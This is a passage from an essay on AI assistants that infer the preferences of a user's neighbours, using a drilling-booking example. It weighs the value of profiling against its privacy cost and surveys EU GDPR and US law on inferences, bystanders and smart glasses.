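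An assistant that gives all twelve neighbours the same 10 per cent estimate avoids most of this, because it has observed only that they live there. An address can itself be revealing, for example if the building is a hostel for people recovering from addiction, but in an ordinary block of flats a single estimate for everyone exposes nobody. The estimate may still lead the assistant to treat the neighbours badly, for example by sending every early delivery past people it considers tolerant. That is a fairness problem, and hiding the statistic would not be the best remedy.

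### Ninety cents a neighbour

If being profiled bothers people, that should be counted as a harm to them, as the noise is. The drilling example sets an upper limit on what profiling could be worth. If each of the twelve neighbours has a 10 per cent chance of being badly affected, knowing exactly how many are has an expected value of 10.80 euros, or 90 cents per neighbour. If the harm of being profiled averages more than 90 cents per neighbour, profiling does more harm than good even if it never makes a mistake. The limit is 25 cents if the chance is 5 per cent and 34 cents if it is 20 per cent.

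Real profiles make mistakes. Suppose the assistant flags 70 per cent of the badly affected neighbours and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. A flagged neighbour then has about a 44 per cent chance of being badly affected, and an unflagged neighbour has a 3.6 per cent chance. The assistant would book seven o'clock if it flagged two people or fewer. This raises the expected result from 2.40 to 7 euros, so the profiles are worth 4.60 euros, or 38 cents each. The search alone, at close to 3 dollars a person, would cost more than even perfect knowledge was worth. That cost protects the neighbours for now, but it will probably fall.

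Nobody has measured how much people value not being profiled by a neighbour's assistant. *Profiling for Pennies* analysed comments on a social media case in which AI search tools had compiled students' details, and found a widespread sense of violation and helplessness. People who comment on such a case are more upset than most, so their reactions don't give an average. But a few strong objections are enough to raise the average above 90 cents. If eleven neighbours don't care at all and the twelfth would pay 20 euros to stay out of any file, perhaps because she is hiding from a former husband, the average is about 1.67 euros. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that does 1,000 euros' worth of harm adds an expected cost of one euro for each person at risk.

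The best argument for profiling is that an assistant can reuse a profile. If the user plans ten noisy jobs and perfect knowledge is worth 10.80 euros each time, the limit rises to 9 euros a neighbour. The benefit is substantial, and some of it goes to the neighbours, who get to sleep. But people change jobs, recover from illnesses and move out, so a profile becomes less accurate with age. Keeping it also gives the assistant more chances to reveal it or use it for something else.

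A notice on the stairs provides much of the same benefit without keeping a file on anyone. In the version where half of the badly affected neighbours object and nobody else does, the notice was worth 7.50 euros before counting anyone's effort. Perfect knowledge would then add only about 3.30 euros, or 27 cents a neighbour. If almost nobody answers the notice, perfect knowledge would add about 79 cents a neighbour. A developer who wants to avoid profiling should therefore put some effort into notices that people can read and answer.

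The notice also lets neighbours decide what the user learns about them. The night worker can write "please not before noon" without giving a reason. Someone who is ill can ask for another day without mentioning the illness, and someone who would rather put up with the drill than contact a neighbour can say nothing. To keep this advantage, the notice should ask which times don't suit people, but not why.

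### Designs that need less data

The simplest precaution is to use group estimates whenever they are good enough. An assistant should start with the figure for the whole building and look at the doorbells only if more specific information could change the booking. Even then, a notice or a different kind of booking is better than twelve searches.

Some personal information will reach the assistant anyway because the user's messages contain it. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points out that data about other people on a user's phone may go to a company's servers, where it could be reused by the company. The organisation wants assistants to process as much as possible on the device, and only for limited purposes that the user knows about. Xuan and colleagues showed that a small model on a phone can already personalise some kinds of help. Processing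 on the device keeps the neighbours' details from the company, but not from the user, who owns the phone.

Developers can also control what happens to the data inside the system. Some systems reviewed by Chen and colleagues filter out bystanders' voices or images before the model processes them, or check a note for personal details before saving it. Researchers had implemented or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks in the review, while 70 had nothing beyond a proposal. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) highlights information-flow control, which labels data by origin and restricts where anything derived from them may go. Of the mechanisms it surveys, only this one covers both leaks that arise from combining data and inferences that build up across sessions. With such labels, the builders' e-mail could include the starting time but not the neighbour's shifts. The survey found no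 benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy, so a developer would struggle to prove that the restrictions work.

Once the builders have finished, the assistant should delete what it learned about individual neighbours. It can keep a general lesson, such as that a notice in this building gets replies within two days. It should also keep any request that someone clearly wants it to remember. If a neighbour asks the user never to drill on Saturdays and the assistant deletes the request, the neighbour would have to repeat it before every job. The assistant should store the request without any guess about the neighbour's religion.

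Finally, the assistant shouldn't tell the user what it has inferred about particular neighbours. Silence may not be enough, because the booking itself can reveal something about them. If the user knew that her assistant had perfect information and it chose the later start, she could conclude that at least two of the twelve were badly affected. That would raise the probability for each of them from 10 to about 20 per cent. With only one neighbour, a decision that depended on his health or working hours could reveal them completely.

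An assistant that uses a group estimate doesn't have this problem, and it can also answer honestly when the user asks why the builders are coming later. It can say that early drilling badly affects about one person in eight in this city, that twelve households would hear it, and that the expected harm is slightly greater than the 60 euros she would save.

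## What the law requires toward people who are not users

If an assistant guesses when a user's neighbour sleeps, the law may protect the neighbour even though he has never used the assistant. In the European Union, this protection comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, customer or not. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing data, even briefly. Most of the legal duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data.

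### When a guess is personal data

Under EU law, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if the information is an opinion or is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. The court said that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. In *YS* (2014), the same court had held that an official's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts in the analysis were. An assistant's guess about a neighbour is closer to the examiner's comments, because it assesses him and influences how the assistant treats him.

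| What the assistant holds in the drilling example | Likely status under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Early drilling badly affects 10 per cent of adults | Not personal data |
| The same 10 per cent, applied to all twelve households | Probably not personal data |
| The neighbour with the note on his door has a 53 per cent chance of being badly affected | Personal data |
| The neighbour with a certain surname has a 20 per cent chance of keeping Saturday as a day of rest | Personal data, probably of a sensitive kind |

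The second row is open to argument, because the estimate affects the neighbours. But an effect on people is not enough to make information their personal data. A bus timetable affects everyone who lives along the route, and it is not their personal data.

The GDPR largely does not cover inference from general statistics. It protects people who answer a noise survey for as long as someone holds their individual answers, but a developer can apply the resulting percentage to a building without informing the residents. The GDPR applies again once the assistant combines that percentage with information about a particular neighbour, such as when he opens his shutters.

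Calling a dataset anonymous also doesn't make it anonymous. According to a summary published by Europrivacy, Italy's regulator fined IQVIA, a health-data company with records on about a million patients, 7 million euros in September 2026. IQVIA claimed that the records were anonymous, but each patient had a permanent code that could be combined with details such as year of birth, diagnoses and location to single people out. A developer who works out noise sensitivity for very small groups could make the same mistake.

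Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. For example, "third floor, left, works nights" might be anonymous to a research firm that doesn't know the address, but the woman who lives downstairs would know who it describes.

### The user may be exempt while the provider is not

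The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. A woman who writes in her diary that the man upstairs works nights has no obligations to him under it, and she is probably also exempt when she asks an assistant to book builders for her own flat. A landlord who uses the assistant to manage eight flats as a business wouldn't be exempt.

The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In the *Ryneš* case (2014), a man put up a camera after attacks on his house, and the court held that the exemption did not cover him because the camera also filmed the public footpath.

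The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied the exemption to smart glasses in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (Statement 1/2026, 13 October 2026). According to the EDPB, the exemption covers a wearer who shares a photo only with a friend or relative, but not one who posts it publicly or wears the glasses for work. The law still applies to the makers of the glasses and the providers of linked AI services in either case. A provider that analyses an image from the camera to answer the wearer's question may be a controller for the data of everyone else in the picture, and it can't rely on the wearer to fulfil its own duty to inform them.

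The same reasoning should apply to text. If a provider's servers infer from a user's messages that her neighbour is ill, the provider probably has duties to the neighbour, even though the user has none. If the inference happens entirely on her phone and the company never handles the data, it is less clear that anyone has duties to him. A design that keeps the neighbour's details from the company may therefore leave him with nobody to complain to.

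### The duty to inform

When an organisation gets someone's personal data from another source, Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires it to tell that person within a month what data it holds, where the data came from and why it wants them. The duty also covers data the organisation has generated itself.

The EDPB's 2021 decision on WhatsApp is the nearest precedent for a neighbour who appears in somebody else's messages. When users let the app search their address books for contacts, it also processed the numbers of people without accounts and turned them into codes. WhatsApp argued that the codes were anonymous because each could stand for at least 16 numbers. The EDPB decided that the company had enough other information to single people out, so the codes were personal data and WhatsApp should have informed the non-users. The Irish regulator fined WhatsApp 225 million euros for this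 and other transparency failures, and the company challenged the decision in the EU courts.

An organisation doesn't have to inform people if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, for instance by publishing the information. An assistant's provider would probably rely on this exception. To write to "the man upstairs", it would first have to find out who he is, and the GDPR doesn't require an organisation to identify someone merely to comply with it. If the provider published the information on a web page instead, he would have no reason to read it.

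A stranger has a stronger claim to be informed when a camera films him than when his neighbour describes him in detail to an assistant. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that footage from body cameras worn by ticket inspectors comes directly from the people filmed. Whoever films them must therefore inform them at the time of recording, and can't rely on the exception for disproportionate effort.

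### Legal bases and sensitive traits

A controller also needs a legal basis for processing. A contract can provide one, but only if it is with the person concerned, so the user's agreement with her assistant's provider doesn't cover her neighbours. Consent is another basis, but they haven't given it. This leaves legitimate interests, which involves three tests: the purpose must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people affected must not override it.

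Sparing the neighbours a bad morning is clearly a legitimate purpose. Searching for all twelve online would probably fail the test of necessity, because a notice on the stairs would largely achieve the same purpose with far less data. Using what the night worker told the user in person is more likely to pass, since he would reasonably expect her to act on it.

The rules are stricter for data that reveal someone's health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. Legitimate interests aren't enough, and the usual exceptions are explicit consent or that the person has manifestly made the information public. The Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly. It held in 2022 that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, and in 2024 that an order from an online pharmacy is health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. Norway's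 regulator took a similar view in its October 2026 decision on the advertising firm Xandr, which Europrivacy also summarises. It treated the fact that someone uses Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people, as data about sexual orientation.

It is unclear whether a 20 per cent chance that a neighbour observes a Saturday Sabbath is enough for the strict rule to apply. If it is, the rule applies even when the assistant uses the estimate only to avoid disturbing him. Using an estimate for the whole neighbourhood avoids the problem.

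Xandr had also relied on consent that Grindr collected, which the regulator found invalid. Each company had to check the consent for itself. The fine was 8.6 million euros. By analogy, if a user says her neighbours agreed to a file on them, the provider can't treat her word as their consent.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the GDPR gives people much more control over the data used in an analysis than over the conclusions drawn from it. For example, a user's neighbour can have a wrong date of birth corrected, but would find it harder to correct an estimate that there is a 20 per cent chance he observes a Saturday Sabbath. That estimate may have been a fair summary of the evidence even if he has never observed one.

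They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences. These are inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify although somebody uses them for important decisions. Before drawing one, the controller would have to explain

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question, and
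3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. In the case of the surname on the doorbell, many people would reject the first answer whatever the statistics showed. The second answer is easy, because religion can be relevant to choosing a Saturday. The third depends on where the 20 per cent figure came from.

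One argument against the proposal is that existing law already provides some of the protection it seeks. Since *Nowak*, the Court of Justice has held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it (2023), and that people are entitled to an explanation of how such a score was reached (2025). "Reasonable" is also a vague standard, and regulators would end up deciding which generalisations a society should tolerate. Companies would object that the explanations expose trade secrets, as Wachter and Mittelstadt expected.

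The right to contest an inference might not cover many guesses about neighbours, because whether to drill for an hour is hardly an important decision. Bystanders also can't challenge an inference they have never heard of. The duty to justify an inference in advance seems more useful to them, because it doesn't require them to act. A developer could answer the three questions once for each estimation method, without waiting for a law.

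### Smart glasses as a test

Smart glasses make these requirements harder to apply, because their cameras and microphones can send an assistant data about everyone the wearer passes. *Smart Glasses*, by the Polish regulator UODO, cites a January 2026 survey by the French regulator, CNIL, in which 67 per cent of respondents considered the glasses a threat to privacy. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 61 per cent of adults failed to recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal.

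Consent is a poor legal basis for filming strangers. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), the EDPB expects makers and providers of smart glasses to have difficulty getting consent from bystanders, and it doesn't accept consent given after the recording. Relying on legitimate interests requires a case-by-case assessment. This would be especially hard to do for training AI models on the footage, because training goes beyond the service the wearer asked for and bystanders wouldn't expect it.

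Hamburg's data-protection authority went further in a report of 10 September 2026, for which it took Meta's glasses apart and examined the companion app's network traffic. It found that the warning light was often too dim to notice, as PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* reports, and held wearers responsible as well as Meta. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) adds that the authority thinks wearers "generally" may not record people outside their close family and friends, and that Meta will usually lack a legal basis for training its models on such recordings.

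This seems to leave little of the household exemption for anyone who wears the glasses in the street. The law firm Noerr considers the German approach too strict. In *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, Noerr points out that German regulators once insisted on blurring buildings in Google Street View, and that Hamburg has now ended automatic blurring. Privacy expectations do change, though people may always care more about images of their faces than of their homes.

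Evidence of what Meta has done to protect bystanders comes partly from Meta itself. Its glasses have a recording light, and RTÉ reports Meta's statement that the camera stops working if someone covers the light. At a hearing in Amsterdam in November 2026, Meta argued that it "currently" doesn't process data in the EU for AI training, which doesn't rule out doing so later. It also said that it blurs faces before images reach its servers. Soares reports both claims, which she got from a lawyer for the other side. Her organisation disputes the blurring because its tests found that Meta AI could describe faces and identify public figures. Meta also argued that the wearer is responsible in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's position. According to Punto Informatico's *Smart glass*, the EDPB suggests that makers adopt measures including shorter storage, face blurring and restrictions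 in sensitive places, but these are recommendations and don't describe current products.

Blurring hides who a bystander is, but an assistant could still guess what he wants from details such as a wheelchair, a uniform or a hand held up to block the lens. The EU's AI Act bans using biometric data such as faces to deduce an individual's religion, politics or sexual orientation. Most other guesses about a bystander fall under the general rules above. A warning light shows him only that a camera is running. None of these measures applies to an assistant that assumes, without filming him, that he wants what the average resident wants.

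### Changes under discussion in the EU

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a revision of the GDPR. The revision is not law. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, and any part of the revision may change in the negotiations that follow.

A new Article 88bis would state that organisations may process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI systems, on the basis of legitimate interests. Many companies already claim this basis, but its use for AI is disputed. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports an objection from the privacy organisation noyb that the article would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company. The twelve neighbours are in that position. noyb also says that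 the Council wants to narrow the definition of personal data, but Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the text keeps the definition and adds a provision on data with names replaced by codes. The Council would also relax the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations, which might well include guesses about noise.

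The European Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to such processing. The Council replaced it with the ordinary right to object, under which, Soares explains, a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. The EDPB supports the unconditional right, which would help a neighbour who knows about the assistant. But a provider that promises never to model him would have to keep some record of who he is.

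### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal statutes cover particular fields, such as credit reports and medical records. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a maker that breaks a privacy promise is at greater legal risk than one that made no promise. Other requirements depend largely on state law.

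California's consumer privacy law comes closest to regulating preference models. It counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see them. Businesses don't need a legal basis before they process personal information, and the law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so a user's neighbour in California might be able to see an assistant's guess about him but not have it deleted.

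Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint, and it lets people sue over violations. Clayton Zellmer, who had never had a Facebook account, sued Facebook because friends had uploaded photos of him and the company had turned the faces in them into strings of numbers. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2024 because those numbers couldn't identify a non-user. European regulators had earlier concluded that the codes WhatsApp made from non-users' phone numbers could identify those people.
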